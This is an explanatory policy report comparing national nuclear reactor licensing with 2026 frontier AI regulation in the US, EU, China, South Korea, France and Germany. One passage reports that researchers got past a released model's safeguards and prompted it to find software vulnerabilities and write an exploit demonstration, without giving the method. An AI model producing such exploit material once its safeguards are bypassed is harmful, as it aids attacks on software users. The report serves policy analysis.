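The IAEA started a separate harmonization initiative in 2022. In 2026 it published a toolkit with templates and methods for using another regulator's review and handling differences between national rules, according to ONR (2026). The next step is a common framework for reviewing advanced reactors, which could save regulators from repeating some of the technical work. Each country would still decide what to do with the results.

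Regulators have come closest to a joint review with the BWRX-300, a small American reactor. The American and Canadian regulators started working on it together in 2022, and Britain's joined in 2024. *International Collaboration* (Vary, 2026) lists five joint reports by the Canadian and American regulators, on topics including the reactor's fuel and its steel-and-concrete containment. Canada's regulator took 26 months to review an application to build one, compared with the usual 32, and Vary, one of its directors, credits the collaboration, according to ANS's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. The shorter review is useful, but it is only one case, and the account comes from an official whose agency did the work.

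Canada licensed construction of the reactor in April 2025. The NRC still did its own review of TVA's application to build one in Tennessee. Under the NRC's agreement with the Canadian and British regulators, each regulator "may take" the others' results into account but doesn't have to. ONR completed part of its assessment in December 2025 and then scaled back its involvement because Britain had chosen a different reactor for its first small-reactor project.

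European regulators have tried joint reviews too. The French, Finnish and Czech regulators examined Nuward, a small reactor EDF is developing, and the Polish, Swedish and Dutch regulators joined for a second phase, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Nuward SMR clears second review phase*. This early design review did not authorize construction. Five European regulators have also observed Britain's assessment of the Rolls-Royce small reactor. That may soon be useful in Sweden, where a utility chose the reactor in June 2026. British and Swedish regulators have since held a workshop on working together, according to nuclear-news' *Building the foundations for regulatory collaboration* (2026).

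### Has anyone accepted a foreign approval outright?

The United States and Britain have come closest to convergence on paper. In September 2025, their regulators agreed to "mutually recognise" each other's assessments and to use as much as possible of any review the other has completed. They aim to review new designs within two years. But ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) explains that each regulator will still check that the work meets its own country's law and make its own decision, so approval in one country does not count as approval in the other.

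TerraPower's Natrium, an American reactor cooled by liquid sodium, is an early test of how far safety rules have converged. The American regulator approved construction of one in Wyoming in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Three months later, British regulators began their own three-step assessment, according to ONR's *TerraPower Natrium 3 Step Generic Design Assessment starts* (2026). They may finish sooner because of the American work, but the American approval didn't exempt TerraPower from the British process.

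The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear experience when it bought four South Korean reactors, but it still did its own licensing. Its new regulator could have refused the license. It relied heavily on the South Korean regulator's review of the same design and concentrated on what was different, such as the desert heat and the warmer seawater. The regulator took about 18 months to issue the construction license for the first two reactors.

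None of these regulators has accepted another's reactor approval in place of its own. One reason is that a foreign approval doesn't cover the local site or the plant's operator, though a regulator could review those separately and accept the rest. Another is that each regulator has to answer to its own government and public if something goes wrong, and it can't defend itself by saying that officials in another country checked the design.

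Nuclear regulators accept foreign approvals for some containers used to transport radioactive material. Under the IAEA's transport rules, certain heavy-duty containers need approval only from the country where they were designed, if they don't carry material that could start a chain reaction. Some countries, including the United States, still validate the foreign certificate. A container may cross several borders on one trip, and a full review at each border would make shipping impractical. A reactor stays in one country for 60 years or more, so that country has much more reason to do its own review, and the delay matters much less.

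## How do the same countries regulate frontier AI today?

Each country's nuclear regulator issues its own reactor approvals and doesn't accept those of other regulators. Most of the same countries don't require such approval for frontier AI. As of December 2026, a company can launch a new model in France, Germany or South Korea without permission, though it must file a lot of paperwork with the authorities. China requires approval before a company offers a chatbot to the public. The United States has no licensing law, but in June 2026 its government made one company withdraw two models three days after their launch.

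France and Germany share the European Union's rules, while American states have added their own.

| Jurisdiction | What the main rules cover | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Models whose hacking skills pass a classified threshold | Commerce Department, through export controls | $1 million and 20 years in prison for willful export violations |
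| California | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nobody, under the state's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation |
| European Union | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China | Public AI services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
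| South Korea | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet other conditions | Science ministry, by ordering a company to stop a violation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### Which models count

The operations in the table are the additions and multiplications a computer performs while training a model. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes

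6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's extra duties apply to this model, but California's and South Korea's rules don't. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and all three sets of rules would apply to it.

Developers can calculate this number before training, which makes it convenient for regulators, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule. That is below all three thresholds, yet V3 was one of the best openly available models of its time. The European Commission can therefore also designate smaller models whose abilities justify it.

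### Washington's voluntary framework

The main US federal policy is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was good at designing biological viruses but bad at hacking would presumably not qualify.

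Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, says it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covers and who has seen it. It was also unclear whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments. If not, the framework could keep foreign regulators from testing American models.

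### How the government made Anthropic withdraw two models

On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order.

The order required a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

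The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders couldn't easily compare its account with the government's because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, the government had not made the order public.

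Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests more often. On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

The order's legal basis was shaky. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it the power it was claiming. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

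### Is this a licensing system?

On the day the government partly relaxed its order against Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners. It had planned a general launch but limited it at the government's request. On July 8, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organizations could use new models early (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases.

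Conner's Lawfare article calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and Conner makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner also worries that a president could use this power to favor political allies. Critics on the right had already reached the same conclusion about licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had described the executive order as a disguised preapproval regime.

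A legal objection to this description comes from another Just Security article, which argued that the government could not lawfully require permits for AI models without authorization from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop it from trying. But OpenAI agreed to the government's request without waiting for a court to rule, and it had good reason to, having just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight.

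"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how the largest American developers were treated that summer, though that description is based on one order and one request. The system lacks most of what makes a nuclear license useful. A reactor owner can read the rules in advance, get written reasons for a refusal, and appeal. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

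The administration has preferred voluntary commitments in other areas. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

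### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it, with a summary of their risk assessment.

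Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use its best model for months before selling it. The law protects employees who report dangers. But the state doesn't check models before release, and the attorney general can only sue for penalties.

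New York's RAISE Act doesn't apply until January 1, 2027. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without that ban, much closer to California's law. The final act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

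President Trump wants to replace laws like these with a single national policy. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that a December 2025 executive order seeks to discourage state rules and directs White House advisers to work with Congress on a federal law that would override them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

### The bills before Congress

Several proposals would make the federal rules mandatory, though none has become law.

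- In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would require risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its national standards are meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.
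- Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September. It would also override state laws.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill of their own that month, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
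- In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a framework of mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, described by Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested a different kind of regulator. It would resemble FINRA, an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under a government agency's supervision. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

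The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* considers this workable but warns about the funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings were far too generous. The article therefore argues that industry money should not fund the writing of the standards. It adds that governments in Brussels or Seoul would be unlikely to accept safety standards from a body that American companies fund.

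On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) gives the details. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as sales. The evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee.

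This would go well beyond the rules now in force in any of the five countries. It would be closer to nuclear regulation, in which a utility needs permission before it starts building, not only before it sells electricity.

The speed limit might be a waiting period before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models.

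The outline met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). When a company proposes its own regulation, people may suspect it of shaping the rules to suit itself, for instance by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already does some of what it wants the law to require. But the outline would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be a strange request if the company only wanted to hurt its rivals.

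Another worry is that slowing American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. Amodei proposes combining the limits with strict controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. The more immediate obstacle is political. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to act, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed.

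### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers have further duties. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

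The Act doesn't explain how to do all this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, developers examine four risks in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They write a safety framework and a report on each model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The model report is normally due by launch, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before launching.

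Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it follows the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can fine a developer or order it to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Before August, the Commission had to rely more on developers' voluntary cooperation. On June 1 it confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to the Mythos model launched in April, according to PPC Land. Eleven days later, the United States issued its order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A similar order for the April model would have prevented European officials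 from using it without an American license.

The EU is also delaying other AI rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to delay many of them until December 2027. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, though developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

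### What France and Germany decide for themselves

In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued against binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act provides for a code of practice, but it also sets binding rules for these models and has a regulator enforce them.

National authorities mainly supervise particular uses of AI. The German government's draft law makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, the main supervisor. France plans to divide the work among several existing bodies, coordinated by its consumer protection authority. If either country thinks a general-purpose model is too dangerous, it must take the matter to the European Commission, although other laws may let it take some action itself. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped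 ChatGPT from operating there for about a month.

Each country remains responsible for its own national security, and France and Germany have both set up bodies that study advanced AI. France founded its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025. INESIA is a network of existing organizations and has no regulatory powers. LawAI reported that Germany has also established an AI Security Institute.

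This division of labor is almost the reverse of the nuclear one. Officials in Brussels handle the detailed supervision of frontier AI, while French and German officials each license or close their own reactors under broad European directives.

### China's approval before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or to models that a company uses only internally. Providers must assess the security of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. In practice, this requirement covers general chatbots. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had listed 346 services that had completed this process.

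Officials examine the filing, and the provider can't launch until they accept it. A national standard describes what they expect, including a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. In separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of questions that it should not answer and no more than 5% of questions that it should answer.

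The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that undermines the state or "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A regulator would learn little from these tests about whether a model could escape human control or help a skilled biologist build a weapon.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published under the regulator's guidance in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is advisory and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks without setting specific tests. Of the five countries, China has the strictest control over launches, but it uses that control mainly to regulate content.

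Providers must also label AI-generated content, report illegal content and correct the model when it produces any. The regulator can order changes or suspend a service, and can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### South Korea's new law

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Under its decree, the Act's safety duties apply to models that reach 10²⁶ operations, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Fewer models will meet all three conditions than would meet the operations threshold alone. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

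South Korea also requires providers of generative AI, whatever its size, to tell users in advance that a service uses AI and to label what it produces. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

The ministry doesn't approve models before release, but it can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. It can fine a developer for skipping the risk assessment only if the developer also ignores such an order, and the fine is at most 30 million won. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt. Bad publicity would cost a company that earns billions of dollars much more than the fine.

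### One model, four launches

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the European code and wants to launch a chatbot in all four places on December 15, 2026, based on that model.

The company's first deadline comes long before the launch. It has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which it can calculate in advance, so the notice is probably due before training begins. The company also appoints a representative in the EU and another in South Korea.

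The Chinese filing has to start months ahead because the company can't control when officials will finish. In reality, the company would probably not offer its model in China. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer theirs there, Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet services, and the US government might object. This example assumes that a Chinese partner runs the service and files the documents with the regulator's office in its province.

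In the autumn, the company asks the American government whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can offer the government up to 30 days of access before any trusted partner receives the model. The law doesn't require this, but after June 2026 the company's lawyers would probably recommend it. Officials could ask for a smaller launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, which would put the December 15 launch in doubt in every country.

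By launch day, the company publishes its report for California and sends a longer one to the AI Office. In South Korea, it labels the chatbot's output and submits its risk assessment to the ministry. New York's law doesn't apply to the company until about two weeks after launch.

| Document | Who receives it | Could it serve elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of passing 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | No |
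| Safety framework | AI Office and, in a published version, the Californian public | Yes, with small changes, including in New York from January |
| Risk assessment of the model | AI Office in full, South Korean ministry as results, Californian public as a summary | Yes, this is the most reusable document |
| Summary of training data | The public, on the EU's template | Partly, because another Californian law requires a similar summary |
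| Security assessment and test questions | Cyberspace Administration of China | Hardly at all |
| Early access to the model | US government | The test results could, but some may be classified |

A company could therefore reuse most of a good risk assessment across California, the EU and South Korea. It would still have to adapt the assessment because the requirements differ. For example, the EU expects an analysis of manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention. None of these authorities has to accept another's judgment. California's law lets the state recognize compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but not with a European one.

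The Chinese documents are separate for the more basic reason that the chatbot would behave differently in China. To pass the Chinese tests, the partner would have to retrain the model or add filters so that the chatbot refuses questions it answers elsewhere. European evaluators tested a version without these changes, so even an honest exchange of results might mislead both sides.

The company's duties would also differ if thieves copied the model's weights in February 2027. Under the European code, the company would have five days to report a serious security breach like this to the AI Office. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so the company might have nothing to report there. South Korea's Act requires a system for handling incidents but sets no reporting deadline. If the breach also affected the Chinese partner's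 network, general cybersecurity rules could give the partner as little as four hours to report it.

If the company hid its risks from everyone, the EU could fine it up to $60 million, or 3% of its revenue. California could fine it at most $1 million per violation, and South Korea could fine it about $20,000 if the company also ignored an order to comply. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to write its risk assessment for the EU first and adapt it for the others.

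## Which causes of nuclear divergence are also at work in AI?

A company can already use much of the same risk assessment in California, the EU and South Korea, so national AI rules may grow more alike. They may also drift apart, as national nuclear programs did after a similar start. The outcome depends partly on whether the causes that divided the nuclear programs also affect AI, though it isn't obvious that nuclear power is a fair guide to AI.

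### What researchers use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, looked for scholarly works that study nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Her paper, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, sorts the 43 works that met its criteria into four groups.

Some works study the early nuclear years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed American plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Toby Ord, for example, describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that AI developers shouldn't count on secrecy to give them time for safety work at the end. Other works borrow from Cold War strategy. In one proposal, rival powers would deter each other from building a dominant AI by threatening the computers it needs. Others discuss whether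 AI needs arms control treaties or an international body like the IAEA.

The remaining group, on domestic safety regulation, is the newest. The seven works that Hatz cites for it all date from 2024 or 2025, and Hatz suggests that the EU's AI Act and the new national AI safety institutes created a demand for practical advice. Several recommend a single outside body with a clear mandate to audit developers or respond to incidents. They draw on aviation, medicines and finance as well as nuclear power. This group is the closest to the history of the five nuclear programs, while most of the wider debate is about weapons.

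Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. It can also help them see that a policy won't work. For instance, inspectors can find traces of enriched uranium, but a copied model leaves no such traces, so inspectors of AI would need to look for something else, such as large numbers of advanced chips.

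That argument is sound, but the review is weaker evidence for it than a reader might expect from a sample of 43. Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI. The sample therefore consists mostly of works by people who had already decided that the comparison was worth making.

### Objections to the analogy

Critics usually object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because AI is software, has many uses, changes quickly and comes from private companies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the controls on nuclear material as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken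 large numbers to China, and better algorithms can reduce the number a developer needs.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly, and that anyone with a copy can cheaply remove its safeguards. The paper also argues that AI has no equivalent to the line between a power plant and a bomb factory, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments also have less direct control over AI than over nuclear technology, as companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two.

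Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never so clear. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended. Governments settled the limits through years of negotiation and adopted the controls they could agree on, which weren't necessarily the most reliable. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods early.

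Most of this argument is about stopping the spread of weapons, so it has less bearing on how a country licenses a civil technology. Private ownership, for example, didn't keep the NRC from regulating American utilities. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, would prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and a gradual launch. But that agency decides whether a company may sell a new drug, much as a nuclear regulator decides whether a utility may run a reactor. Critics who reject nuclear weapons controls as a model may therefore still want something that resembles nuclear licensing.

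The ease of copying AI models and the speed at which they are replaced are more serious problems for the comparison with civil nuclear power. A government that refuses to license a reactor can be sure it won't run on its territory, but it can't be sure of this with a model that anyone can download. Reactors also stay in use for decades, which gives regulators time to learn about them, whereas companies often replace frontier models within months.

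### Five countries and too many causes

Even if the comparison is fair, five countries are too few to show how much each cause mattered. There are at least as many possible causes as countries, so several quite different explanations would fit the facts equally well. France, for example, had a state-owned utility, a standard reactor design, a centralized government and a regulator close to the industry at the same time, so France alone can't show how much each contributed to its reactor fleet.

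The countries also influenced each other. France and South Korea learned from American reactors, and German activists learned from French activists, so the five programs are not really separate experiments.

Cases from outside the group and changes within one country help a little. Japan's private utilities built reactors quickly, which counts against the idea that state ownership is necessary for doing so. France stopped ordering reactors and lost its skilled workforce, even though its utility stayed in state hands. But for AI it is more useful to ask how each cause worked and what it depended on. If cheap government loans mattered because private investors were unwilling to pay for reactors, they should matter less for AI, which private investors are eager to fund.

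### Who owns the AI developers?

State ownership helped governments finance a long series of reactors, because it gave access to cheap loans and the state could absorb losses. Private investors often found reactors too slow and too risky, but they have not hesitated to fund AI. According to an article in Foreign Affairs, the biggest American technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, expect to invest trillions of dollars in chips, data centers and the energy to run them. Governments therefore don't need to own AI companies to get advanced models built.

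Most leading developers in all five countries are private, but governments influence them in different ways:

- The United States is an important customer. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.
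- China invests in the industry and can direct it. State investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. State-backed funds also hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and ByteDance, which let them appoint a director. DeepSeek, on the other hand, grew out of a private hedge fund.
- South Korea is running a contest. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models with the help of state-funded chips, and it planned to eliminate teams in stages until two were left.
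- France's state investment bank has put money into Mistral, the country's main developer.
- Germany has no developer at the frontier. Its best-known candidate, Aleph Alpha, gave up competing to build the largest general models in 2024.

Of these, South Korea's contest most resembles the country's nuclear program, in which the government also set out to build a national design. But the sums are small compared with what the American companies spend, and none of these governments appoints the heads of its leading AI companies, whereas France and China appoint the heads of their leading nuclear companies.

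Government money could still affect safety rules, because a ministry that has funded a national champion may not want to burden it. In 2023, France argued against binding EU rules for general-purpose models. This position suited Mistral, which had a former French digital minister as an adviser and shareholder. But Germany and Italy took the same position, so Mistral's interests may not have decided France's position.

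Private ownership also leaves the decision to release a model largely to the company, whose head has more freedom than the head of an electric utility has ever had. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with American presidents, who alone can order a nuclear strike. In both cases one person can make the decision, although a model's harm is slower and less direct because it depends on what users do with it.

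### Standard models and standard tests

France saved time and money by building the same reactor repeatedly, because each new plant needed thousands of workers and parts. This condition does not hold in AI, where training a model is expensive but copying it costs almost nothing. So no country builds the same model repeatedly, or would gain much from doing so.

The main drawback of standardization, that one fault can affect every copy of a design, does apply to AI, and national borders do less to contain the effects. When EDF found cracked pipes in 2021, it had to close French reactors, but South Korea's kept running. A few AI models serve customers in many countries, so a fault in one model, or the response to that fault, can affect customers in all of those countries at once. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 to comply with the American order of June 2026, customers around the world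 lost it for more than two weeks.

Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, but perhaps less than one might hope. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, so their models may share weaknesses. Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the demonstration that had alarmed the government.

Some AI models are easier to repair than reactors. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for all its customers in a day, whereas EDF had to cut out and replace pipes at one plant after another. When a model's weights are public, the developer can publish a better version, but nobody can recall the old one, and some users will keep running it.

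Several countries could give the same test to different models without standardizing the models themselves, just as safety organizations crash different cars into the same kind of barrier. Developers would save the cost of preparing for five tests, and users could still choose among models.

A shared test, however, would have the same gaps in every country. Suppose the test checks only in English whether a model will help make a nerve agent. A model that refuses in English but answers in Korean would pass in all five countries. Developers may also train their models to do well on a test they know, without making them much safer in other situations. Countries could limit both problems by sharing a basic test and adding secret questions of their own.

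Standardization is therefore unlikely to divide national AI programs as it divided the nuclear ones. If anything, relying on the same few models gives countries similar problems. China is a partial exception, because the leading American companies don't offer their models there. But Chinese developers publish many of theirs, and companies elsewhere use them.

### Can the public veto a model?

Opposition stopped reactors where many people distrusted them and some opponents could block them through a court, a state government or a party in the governing coalition. Distrust of AI is common in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 American adults polled in late September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% of all those polled thought it was developing too slowly.

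People in most other countries are less worried about AI than Americans are. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans were more concerned, which tied with Italy for the highest share. South Korea had the lowest, at 16%, and France and Germany were in between. Pew didn't survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Online polls like this one tend to reach richer and more urban people in China, so the real gap may be smaller.

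The regional pattern still held in Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, in which people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several such surveys, adds that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments the most to regulate AI.

Opinion on nuclear power follows a different pattern. The table shows how many people supported and opposed it in Radiant Energy Group's 2023 survey.

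| Country | Support nuclear power | Oppose it | Views on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 61% | 15% | Very favorable in 2024 |
| France | 50% | 25% | Less worried than Americans in 2025 |
| United States | 46% | 25% | Most worried of 25 countries in 2025, with Italy |
| South Korea | 45% | 28% | Least worried of 25 countries in 2025 |
| Germany | 42% | 29% | Less worried than Americans in 2025 |

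Only China is clearly favorable to both technologies. According to Pew Research Center, 59% of Americans favored more nuclear plants in 2025, up 16 points since 2020. Yet Americans are among the most worried about AI. South Koreans are less supportive of nuclear power than Americans are but much less worried about AI. This suggests that countries don't have a fixed attitude to hazardous technologies, and that Germany's history with reactors is a poor guide to how Germans will react to AI.

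These polls reveal little about which policies people want. Of the people who told Radiant Energy Group they tended to oppose nuclear power, 54% still wanted to keep existing plants running and 17% wanted to build more. Americans who think AI is developing too fast may similarly want some rules and still want the products. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about half said the same of promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

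American voters who want to slow AI also lack an obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. West German opponents of nuclear power had the Greens, who eventually helped write the phase-out law. American parties may start competing for these voters, but a majority worrying about AI isn't enough by itself to slow it.

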